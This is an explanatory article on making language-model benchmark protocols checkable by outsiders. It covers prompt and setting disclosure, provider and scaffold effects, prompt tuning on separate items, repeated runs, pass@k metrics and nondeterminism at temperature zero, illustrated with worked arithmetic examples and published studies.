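# Publishing AI evaluation protocols that outsiders can check: prompts, repetition, randomisation, judges, refusals and invalid outputs

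## What an evaluation protocol is, and what it means to be able to check one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to measure what a language model can do. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, regulators consult them when they judge whether it is safe to deploy, and businesses look at them before they use a model. The public mostly sees the result as one number, such as 75% on a mathematics test. That number depends on many decisions about how to ask the questions, how to interpret the replies and what to do when the model gives no reply. Another competent evaluator could have made most of these decisions differently.

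### One question, from item to average

Suppose an evaluator wants to test everyday arithmetic and has written 200 short problems. One of them is: "A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. How many minutes does the journey take?" The evaluator has stored the reference answer, 155, with the problem. Each problem is an *item*, and the evaluator first chooses which items to include and what to count as the right answer to each.

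A program called the *harness* wraps each item in a prompt, sends it to the model, then collects and scores the output. The prompt might be "Solve the problem below and finish with your answer as a number." Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that most prompting strategies amount to templates of this sort. The evaluator chooses the wording and whether to add worked examples or standing instructions.

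The evaluator then chooses the *generation settings*, which include the temperature (how random the choice of each next word is), the reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it answers) and the token limit (a cap on the length of the output, counted in words and pieces of words). The evaluator also picks a *snapshot*, a fixed, dated version of the model, and decides how many times to ask each question. A *repeat* is a planned further attempt whose result counts towards the score. A *retry* is a new attempt that replaces a failed one, for instance after the connection dropped.

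The model's raw output is "The journey takes 155 minutes (2 hours and 35 minutes)." A person would mark it correct. The *scorer* is whatever turns an output into a verdict. Here it is a program, and its *parser*, the part that looks for the answer in the text, takes the last number it finds. The parser therefore extracts 35, and the program marks the answer wrong. If the parser had taken the first number, the program would have marked it correct. On another item, the model reaches the token limit before writing any number, so the evaluator needs a *parse-failure rule* for whether to mark the item wrong, guess, or leave it out. The evaluator could instead have given the outputs to a person or to a second language model, a *judge*, but would then have had to choose the judge and write its instructions.

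The last step is to average the scores, and the same outputs can give different averages depending on how the evaluator treats missing answers. Suppose the model responded to each of 200 items once, and the scorer found 150 correct answers, 40 wrong ones and 10 outputs with no readable answer. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is 150 out of 200, or 75%, which is the *strict accuracy*. If the evaluator drops them, the score is 150 out of 190, or 79%, which is the *answered-only accuracy*, with a *coverage* of 95% (the share of items that received a readable answer).

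All these decisions together make up the *evaluation protocol*. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". Its examples include how items are selected, how prompts are formatted, how the model is queried and how outputs are scored. The network, made up of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, also asks evaluators to record which company served the model, since two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities.

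### Reading, recomputing and rerunning

An outsider who doubts the 75% may be able to read what the evaluator did, recompute the score from the stored outputs, or run the test again. Each of these requires different material.

| What the outsider does | What the evaluator must publish |
|---|---|
| Reads what the evaluator did | The items, or an account of their content and origin; the full prompt; snapshot, provider and date; generation settings; the number of repeats and the rule for retries; the parser's rules, or the judge's name and instructions; the treatment of missing answers; the formula for the average |
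| Recomputes the score | The raw output of every attempt, failed ones included, matched to its item; the reference answers; the scoring code; every verdict a judge or person gave; a list of anything left out |
| Runs the test again | The items and reference answers, the exact prompts and settings, and the harness in the version used. The model, and any judge, tool or search service, must also still be available in the same state |

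A reader of the description can object to a choice, but has to trust that the evaluator's software did what the description says, and sometimes it didn't. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly asked eight models to extract the rules and conditions from written prompts, then audited the study's own analysis. Part of that analysis counted how many runs it took for a model's average output on a prompt to settle. The documentation gave the tolerance as a percentage of the average, but the code applied a fixed amount, which nobody could have discovered from the documentation alone. Under the documented rule, 80 of 98 combinations of prompt and model settled before the last run, compared with 50 under the rule in the code.

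Stored outputs let an outsider catch such things, but how much they can catch depends on what the evaluator stored. With only the verdicts, an outsider can do little more than redo the averaging, while the full text of the replies also lets them rerun the parser and see what it missed. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) contains a study of each kind. The public files for the first study hold 1,800 recorded outcomes, enough to calculate new statistics. Those for the second hold 300 tasks, the answer keys and the original replies, including nine that the parser could not read, and a checking program repeats the parsing, scoring and analysis.

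Rescoring stored replies can change a comparison without querying any model again. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected 27 reference answers in a set of 300 tax cases to apply a floor of zero, then rescored the old replies. The gap between two of the models, Haiku and Gemma, shrank from 14 cases to four. The problem may also be in the scorer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) shows that identical stored outputs can gain or lose points when only the parse-failure rule changes.

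Tests of agents, models that act step by step through software tools, leave a record of actions as well as text. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, includes its simulator, so an outsider can replay the recorded actions and compare the results, as well as rebuild the tables from the scored records. If a judge did the scoring, the evaluator must save the judge's verdicts, because running the judge again means rerunning part of the test. In Nordfors (2026), *The Metanym Game*, twelve models write analogies and grade one another, so the grades are the data. The accompanying package recomputes every published number from these grades without calling a model.

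However, recomputing cannot show that the outputs are genuine or complete. An evaluator might have run the test five times and released only the best run. *Measurement Boundaries* acknowledges a related weakness. Its files carry digital fingerprints that reveal a mismatch between files, but the authors could rewrite both the files and the fingerprints, and no third party dated them. The fingerprints therefore do not prove that the analysis plan came before the data.

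A fresh run is the better test on that point. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, calls a result *reproducible* if a different team obtains it with the original team's materials, and *replicable* if the different team builds its own. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies of commercial language models fit neither definition well, since the model may have changed since the original study. The paper examined 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and had released their materials. Only five were complete enough to run. None of the five fully gave the original results, though two seemed to do so in part. Such a failure is hard to interpret because the materials may be faulty or the model may be different, and some variation is normal, since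 outputs differ from run to run even at temperature zero.

A closed model runs only on its owner's servers, so outsiders can lose the ability to rerun a study that used one. Sarkar gives the example of Johnson and Obradovich's study of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. After OpenAI withdrew the model, their data and code remained open to inspection, but nobody could submit the prompts again. Sarkar's own study had the same problem, even though its models were open, because it reached them through a commercial service that withdrew four of the eight within ten weeks of the measurements. Unlike a closed model, an open one could in principle be run elsewhere by someone with the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), though that would no longer be the system Sarkar measured.

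A model may also change while keeping its name. *CARE-MH* (2026) reran mental-health benchmarks with the same questions and prompts but got different results, probably because the current versions of the models behave differently from the originals. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, describes a further problem with tests that use live web search. Web pages and search indexes change too, so a rerun can give different results even under identical settings.

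A saved output stays the same when a company updates a model or switches it off. Anyone can still use the 293 raw outputs that Sarkar kept to regenerate several of the study's main analyses, including a check of the models' answers against the true structure of the prompts. If Sarkar had kept only summary tables, nobody could check those results now.

### Validity and comparability

Even if the evaluator of the train problem publishes everything, and every outsider who reruns the test gets 75%, the test may not measure everyday arithmetic.

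That is a question of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines *construct validity* as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. It divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The link between phenomenon and task can be weak. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them would not predict how a model copes with larger numbers. The link to the metric can also be weak. The model in the train example understood the problem but lost the mark because of a parenthesis. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the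 benchmarks required specific output formats, which can themselves be hard for a model.

A second kind, *external validity*, is whether results under test conditions carry over to actual use. A model might solve 200 tidy train problems but make mistakes with a real timetable that has a footnote about Sunday services.

Agreement between runs does not establish validity either. Sarkar ranked models by how consistently they returned the same structure for the same prompt. Mistral Large 3 ranked just above the smaller Ministral 3 8B, yet the smaller model recovered 94% of the true annotations and the larger one 84%. Publication still helps with validity indirectly, because an outsider who can see the outputs will notice the parenthesis.

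*Comparability* is a relation between two scores. If one laboratory reports strict accuracy on the train test and another reports answered-only accuracy, their models may score 75% and 79% with the same number of correct answers. Those scores would not be comparable even if both laboratories published their full protocols and all their code. Conversely, an evaluator who tests two models in the same way but publishes only the results has produced comparable scores that outsiders cannot check.

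The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science argues that scoring criteria and graders should be identical for all models, since otherwise the comparison picks up differences in grading. It says prompts and settings may have to vary if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor measure of its ability. This seems right, but readers then need to know the evaluator's aim.

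Published comparisons often leave it unclear whether a gap in scores comes from the models or from the evaluation procedures. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with public weights. In eight, the developers had rerun the rival models under one common setup. In 22, they had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, sometimes because they had no alternative. If such a report doesn't mark the copied scores, a reader cannot tell which explanation is right.

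### Confidence interval, kappa and tau

Even under one protocol, a small gap between two scores may be due to chance. A *confidence interval* is a range around a score that expresses this uncertainty. Evaluators usually give a 95% interval, computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of many such tests. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. If a second model answers 87 correctly, its score falls inside that range, so the four-point lead is weak evidence that it is better.

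The width of the interval depends on what the evaluator is claiming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about the wider population needs a wider interval, because it must also allow for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. A difference between two models can therefore be reliable on the benchmark's own questions but not on similar questions in general. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

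*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose a judge and a person grade the same 100 answers, each marks 80 of them correct, and they give the same verdict on 80. Two graders who each said "correct" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68 answers on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

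*Kendall's tau* is a similar measure for two rankings. It takes every pair of models, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. In Sarkar's study, some prompts had been measured in more than one round, and a second, equally defensible rule for merging the rounds moved the sixth of the eight models up to fourth place and pushed the fourth and fifth down by one. Eight models make 28 pairs, of which 26 keep their order and two reverse it, so tau is (26 − 2) / 28, or about 0.86, even though three of the eight models changed place.

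## Prompts and generation settings

The evaluator in the train example wrote a one-sentence prompt, but the model would also have received any standing instructions and worked examples, plus the formatting that the company running the model adds. An outsider needs the following details to repeat the test.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Rendered prompt | This is the template with the item filled in, exactly as sent. Spacing, line breaks and option labels may not be visible in the template. |
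| System prompt | These standing instructions come before the question. Some harnesses use different ones for different models. |
| Worked examples | Their number, their content and even the character between them can change the answers. |
| Chat formatting | Hidden markers show the model where the user's message begins and ends. An outdated set can damage the answers. |
| Temperature | Harnesses have different defaults, so two evaluators can differ without choosing to. |
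| Reasoning effort | Higher effort usually raises both accuracy and cost. |
| Token limit | A low limit cuts the model off before it answers. |
| Tools | A model with a calculator or web search is taking a different test. |
| Agent software | It decides what the model sees of its earlier steps and when the attempt ends. |
| Provider | The company serving the model may impose its own limits or run a compressed copy. |

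When a report omits the prompt and generation settings, readers may be unable to explain why its score differs from another. Anthropic, an AI company, reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, got an average of 55% over 16 runs. It attributed the gap to different settings but could not tell which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

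### GPQA Diamond in four harnesses

Epoch AI compared four public harnesses and found that no two ran GPQA Diamond the same way, even though the test's questions and options are fixed and the evaluator only has to add a template and choose the settings.

| Harness | Instructions to the model | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and ends with a cue to think step by step | None | 0 for models reached over the internet |
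| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line of the form "Answer: B" | Varies by model, from none to a long text | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Puts the question first, then asks for the letter of the chosen option | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Same wording as simple-evals, without the request to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, at high reasoning effort under different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 of the test's 198 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores also varied within this range when Epoch AI kept the same implementation. The experiment therefore does not rule out a real effect of a few points, because the test is too short to detect one.

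Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually matters little when a modern reasoning model takes a simple test like this one, though it mattered more for earlier models. In a separate comparison, most developers' own GPQA scores were close to Epoch AI's independent results, which supports this conclusion. The ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to be an exception.

### Changing only the wording or the format

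Other researchers have kept the settings fixed and changed only the text. Many harnesses show the model a few worked examples before the question, separated by a character. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different separators on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy differed between the best and worst separators by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B, and the choice of separator could put any of these models first. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", but it averaged 69% across all the separators, so most of them did much less harm than the question mark. Few evaluators would separate examples with a question mark, but "#" and "&", which are common in ordinary text, also caused problems for some models.

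In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and had one model write rephrasings of each problem. A second model discarded any that changed the answer, which left about 20 per problem. Eight models with public weights then answered every version once, and a judge marked the replies. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version.

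The 38.2% counts a problem as solved only if the model answers all of about 20 versions correctly, so an evaluator who picked a single other wording would get a higher score. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. The results for single types of rewording are more useful. Across all models and benchmarks, adding white space made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong.

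Some of those losses may have nothing to do with how models handle wording. Nobody checked the two grading models against human judgement, so a few rephrasings may have dropped facts needed to solve the problem. Phi-4's reply to one reworded problem was that there was too little information. The study also did not repeat the original wording for comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of the loss is ordinary run-to-run variation. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison, on a test of spatial reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave matching answers to two equivalent prompts 85.7% of the time, and to the same prompt sent twice 93.7% of the time. Nearly half of the disagreement would therefore have appeared without any rewording.

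The scorer can also add to the effect. According to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from programs that matched answers too rigidly, and it shrank when a judge read the replies instead. Newer models may also be less sensitive to wording. In *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, the latest and strongest models usually stayed correct when the wording changed. Somewhat weaker models, such as GPT-5.1, did so less often.

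Recent models are still sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the worst result for each kind of change. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points to typing errors and other damage to words, but only 0.4 to paraphrasing. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. These figures come from single runs, so they include some chance variation.

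Changing the prompt affects a ranking more when the models' scores are close. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt reordered their six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, compared 15 models under several prompts. Changing the prompt typically shifted a model's score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Some mid-table models moved several places, but only because their scores were nearly equal.

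### Errors by the company serving the model

For models with public weights, Epoch AI found that the provider affected scores more than the prompt did. It ran several such models on GPQA Diamond, four times each, and changed only the company that served them. If a request failed, it retried up to three times and marked the answer wrong if every retry failed.

Every model's score varied between providers, for several reasons. Some providers rejected requests because they had received too many, while others returned empty answers or cut them off well below the token limit. Several enforced a lower limit than they advertised. Others advertised a limit that was too low for the test. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond, so Epoch AI dropped those providers. Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting from OpenRouter, which relayed the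 requests, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. A few answers took longer than ten minutes or repeated themselves until the tokens ran out.

Providers also served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is awkward for independent evaluators, who want to test a model as soon as it is released.

Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers here because it wanted to measure the providers. It normally clears errors before reporting public results, so a careful evaluator would see smaller gaps than these. But a provider that ignores the reasoning effort setting gives no error message, and retrying would not help.

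The serving software and the interface used to reach the model can also affect scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing only the software that runs the model could move accuracy by several points, although the models ranked the same in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one most harnesses use.

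### The software around an agent

An agent works in a loop in which the model requests an action, the agent software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate its next step. Developers call this software a scaffold or a harness. Epoch AI considers it the largest single influence on agent scores, citing differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on the related SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

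A newer experiment found smaller effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) note that almost all earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and agent program only once, so they could not separate the program's effect from chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in three agent programs and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching programs changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one program. On 445 other tasks, they ruled out a difference between programs of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

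The exceptions included both worse and better results for OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two programs by eight to nine points, and this deficit was associated with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in both runs, while the minimal program mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the software's effect measured on one model holds for another.

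Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is a good example of disclosure for an agent test. It lists the tools and token limits and links to logs containing the full prompt. It also explains why the prompt includes an instruction not to modify the tests. The score is based on the project's original tests, so a sound fix that renames a function could fail them. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software, environment and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It gave the new set-up a new version number and left the older results out of its default graph. Without that record, readers might have mistaken the higher scores for progress by the models.

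Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, would also record the exact build of the test environment and the date of the run. The date matters because a provider can silently point an old name at a new model. The computing resources available during the run belong in the record too. When Anthropic ran the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, agent software and tasks under six resource allowances, from strict limits to no limits, the success rate rose as the limits loosened.

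### The same prompt for every model, or the best for each

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that this misleads businesses, which adapt their prompts to whichever model they buy. They used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for each of five models on eight tasks. The average tau between the rankings before and after rewriting was only 0.23, and on GSM8K a different model ranked first. However, five models make only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent models lowers tau by 0.2. The team also ran the rewriting only once for each model and task, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

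*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of prompting six models on seven benchmarks. With the best method for each model, accuracy was about six points higher on average than with the standard prompt, and the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Almost all of the gain came from asking the models to reason step by step, which raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. The more elaborate methods, which search for good instructions and examples, reached 66.3%. A better shared prompt would therefore have raised accuracy nearly as much as a separate prompt for each model.

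That may not be true of every test. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 on 559 chess puzzles before prompt tuning, but above both once each model had a tuned prompt.

The argument for using the same prompt for every model is that readers can see what they are comparing. Epoch AI warns that adapting the agent software, or scaffold, to each model risks fitting the software to the test and makes direct comparison difficult. It recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most that current systems can do. Developers might also put unequal effort into separate prompts, for example by spending a week tuning the prompt for their own model and an hour on a rival's.

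The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the previous section described, would always hold the scoring constant but let the prompts and settings depend on the purpose. Constant scoring can still mislead when a model could answer the questions but misreads the required format. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 15% for two older models, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, because its scorer gives no marks unless the answer appears in the required form, such as "Answer: B". Epoch AI applied this requirement to every model, so the scoring was constant, but the 15% is almost no evidence of these models' scientific knowledge.

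Under the network's rule, an evaluator interested in scientific knowledge could keep the scorer and change the prompt, perhaps by adding a sample answer in the right form. Sadjoli and colleagues found that one of their models returned empty values when asked to extract data from a delivery note, and they fixed the problem by rewriting the prompt. If the evaluator instead wants to know whether the model will work in a product whose software looks for that exact line, 15% is the right score and the prompt should stay as it is.

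The rule gives a sensible result in both cases, but it doesn't set how much tuning each model should get. An evaluator who tunes prompts separately for each model could allow every model the same number of attempts and publish the shared-prompt score alongside the tuned-prompt score.

### Tuning on separate items

Tuning the prompt biases the reported score if the evaluator uses the same items to choose the prompt and to calculate the score. In the earlier test of 200 arithmetic problems, a model might always solve 130, never solve 30, and have an even chance on each of the other 40, whatever the prompt. Its true accuracy would be (130 + 20) / 200, or 75%.

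The evaluator now tries ten equally good prompts. On the 40 uncertain problems, the model solves 20 on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. The highest of ten such results lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, at roughly 25 problems. The best prompt therefore scores about 155 out of 200, or 77.4%. If an equally good model is tested with only one prompt, the evaluator will on average report a false lead of 2.4 points. On new problems, the winning prompt would average 75%. On a test half as long with the same mix of problems, the bias would be about 3.4 points.

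To prevent this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

- **Exploratory set:** two to five items, for trying things out by hand and reading the replies.
- **Tuning set:** 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** 20–30% of the items, which the evaluator does not look at until the tuning is over and uses only for the final score.

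The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more. On a short benchmark, they would take away questions that the final score needs. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and a score of 75% on 50 questions has a 95% interval of about 12 points either way. Tuning on similar questions from elsewhere would be better, because it would keep all 198 for the final score. The network also recommends using the exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's published score, in case the provider is serving the model badly. Five questions could reveal a model that returns nothing, but not one that scores ten points lower than it should, so the tuning set is better for that check.

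Separate items prevent bias only in the choices that the evaluator makes with them. Aali and colleagues tuned their prompts without the test items, but their six-point gain uses each model's highest test score among the five methods, which reintroduces some bias. That bias can't be large, because step-by-step reasoning alone accounts for 5.7 of the points.

The network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. Publishing the rejected prompts with their scores lets a reader judge how much the result depends on having picked the best prompt. If ten prompts scored between 73% and 77%, the top prompt's lead is probably luck. If nine scored 15% and the tenth scored 60%, the model probably misinterpreted the first nine, and users may run into the same problem. Rejected prompts also show whether evaluators tried as hard to find a good prompt for each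 of the competing models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults was enough to change the ranking on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks.

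## Repetition and randomisation

Even with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, a model's score will usually vary slightly between runs of the same test. Repeating the test measures this chance variation. Randomisation stops a fixed arrangement from favouring one answer or one model. If the right answer is always option A, a model that picks A whatever the question will score 100% on every repeat, and only changing the order of the options will reveal this.

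### Combining repeated attempts

A retry, unlike a repeat, is only for technical failures. An evaluator who also retries wrong answers is running a different test. If a model has a 60% chance of solving an item, a second try after a wrong answer raises that chance to 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

Repeats also have to be independent. Some systems return identical text if the evaluator fixes the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Five repeats with the same seed are then five copies of one attempt, and the model will look perfectly consistent.

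Suppose the model solves the train problem on three of five attempts. In the table, m is the number of attempts, c is the number of correct ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Figure | Formula for one item | Result for 3 out of 5 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | c / m | 0.6 | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| Majority vote | 1 if c > m/2, otherwise 0 | 1 | Is the model right more often than not? |
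| pass@2 | 1 − C(m − c, 2) / C(m, 2) | 0.9 | Will at least one of two attempts succeed? |
| pass^2 | C(c, 2) / C(m, 2) | 0.3 | Will both of two attempts succeed? |
| pass@5 | 1 − C(m − c, 5) / C(m, 5) | 1 | Did any of the five attempts succeed? |
| pass^5 | C(c, 5) / C(m, 5) | 0 | Did all five succeed? |

The five attempts form ten possible pairs. One pair contains only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 9/10, and three pairs contain only right answers, so pass^2 is 3/10. Squaring the mean would give 0.36 for pass^2, but this overestimates on average, because a mean that is too high by chance raises the square more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. The formula in the table is unbiased.

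The mean score suits a user who asks once and takes the answer. Majority voting suits a product that asks several times and returns the most common answer. The vote counts matching answers, not how many were marked correct, so two matching correct answers would beat three different wrong ones. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging leaves the expected score unchanged but voting changes it, so a voted score describes a different system that costs more to run.

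Pass@k is useful when software tests or some other check can identify a success, or when one success in many attempts would be dangerous. Pass^k matters to a business that wants an agent to succeed every time without supervision. Both become less reliable as k approaches the number of attempts, as *Don’t Pass@𝑘* notes for pass@k. With five attempts, for example, one lucky success moves an item's pass@5 from 0 to 1.

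The way repeated runs are summarised can change a score greatly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two agent programs on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. In one of these set-ups, DeepSWE-preview succeeded on 34.4% of attempts. Its pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) was 52.9%, and its pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) was 15.5%.

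Two models with the same mean score can also fail in different ways. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), whose researchers run each task five times, distinguishes an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. An agent that always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks has a pass^5 of 70%, while one with a 70% chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of about 17%. A business could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it always fails, but it could not avoid the second agent's failures this way.

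Some evaluators run the whole test several times and report only the best run. In the earlier test of 200 arithmetic problems, the model always solved 130, never solved 30 and had an even chance of solving each of the other 40, so its true accuracy was 75%. The best of five runs would score about 76.8% on average. Pass@5 instead takes the best result on each item separately and would be about 84.4%. The best run's score is unlikely to be useful to users, and it rises with the number of runs even if the model stays the same.

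When two models are compared on one agent task, which model scores higher can depend on the run chosen. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports three runs of an expense-reimbursement task. Qwen led Gemini by 0.80 to 0.10 on the first, but Gemini led by 0.70 to 0.10 on the last.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text across runs, even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score.

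Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. The model then generates the rest of the answer from different text.

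Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four small open models that they ran themselves, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, some disguised with look-alike characters. When they repeated the test at temperature zero, only 12% to 58% of the responses were byte-for-byte identical, and they traced the differences to batching.

Most of the changes in wording did not affect the result. The verdict on whether a model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and these changes nearly cancelled out. The study's main measure, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, moved by one to six percentage points over four to eight repeats per model. Zhang and colleagues caution that the changes might not cancel out in other conditions.

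How much the text varies depends on the model, the server and the prompt:

- In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini produced a different output about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time.
- *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) ran each of three coding prompts 50 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 6, 14 and 21 distinct outputs, while Mistral Medium produced 50 on one prompt. A small model served through LM Studio, RNJ-1, repeated itself exactly on two prompts. On the third, only the first request after the model had loaded gave a different output.
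- *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites studies in which outputs still varied with temperature zero, a fixed seed and only one request in each batch.

Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because each action affects what the model sees next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Across the ten runs of each set-up, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a reported improvement of two or three points could easily be due to chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to measure the spread on their own test, since these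 figures will not hold for every task and model.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. With the same agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to make the results reproducible may get a worse score and will still need repeats.

### More repeats or more items

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the test, and repeats cannot reduce this source of error. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard formula that separates it from variation between attempts:

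Standard error = √[(B + W/R) / N]

N is the number of items and R the number of attempts at each. B is the variance between items in the model's probability of success. W is the variance between attempts at the same item, which is p(1 − p) for an item with success probability p, averaged over all items. Adding attempts reduces only the W/R term, while adding items reduces the contribution of both B and W/R. The formula treats the items as a sample from a wider population. If a claim covers only the items in the test, B is omitted and the standard error is √[W / (N × R)].

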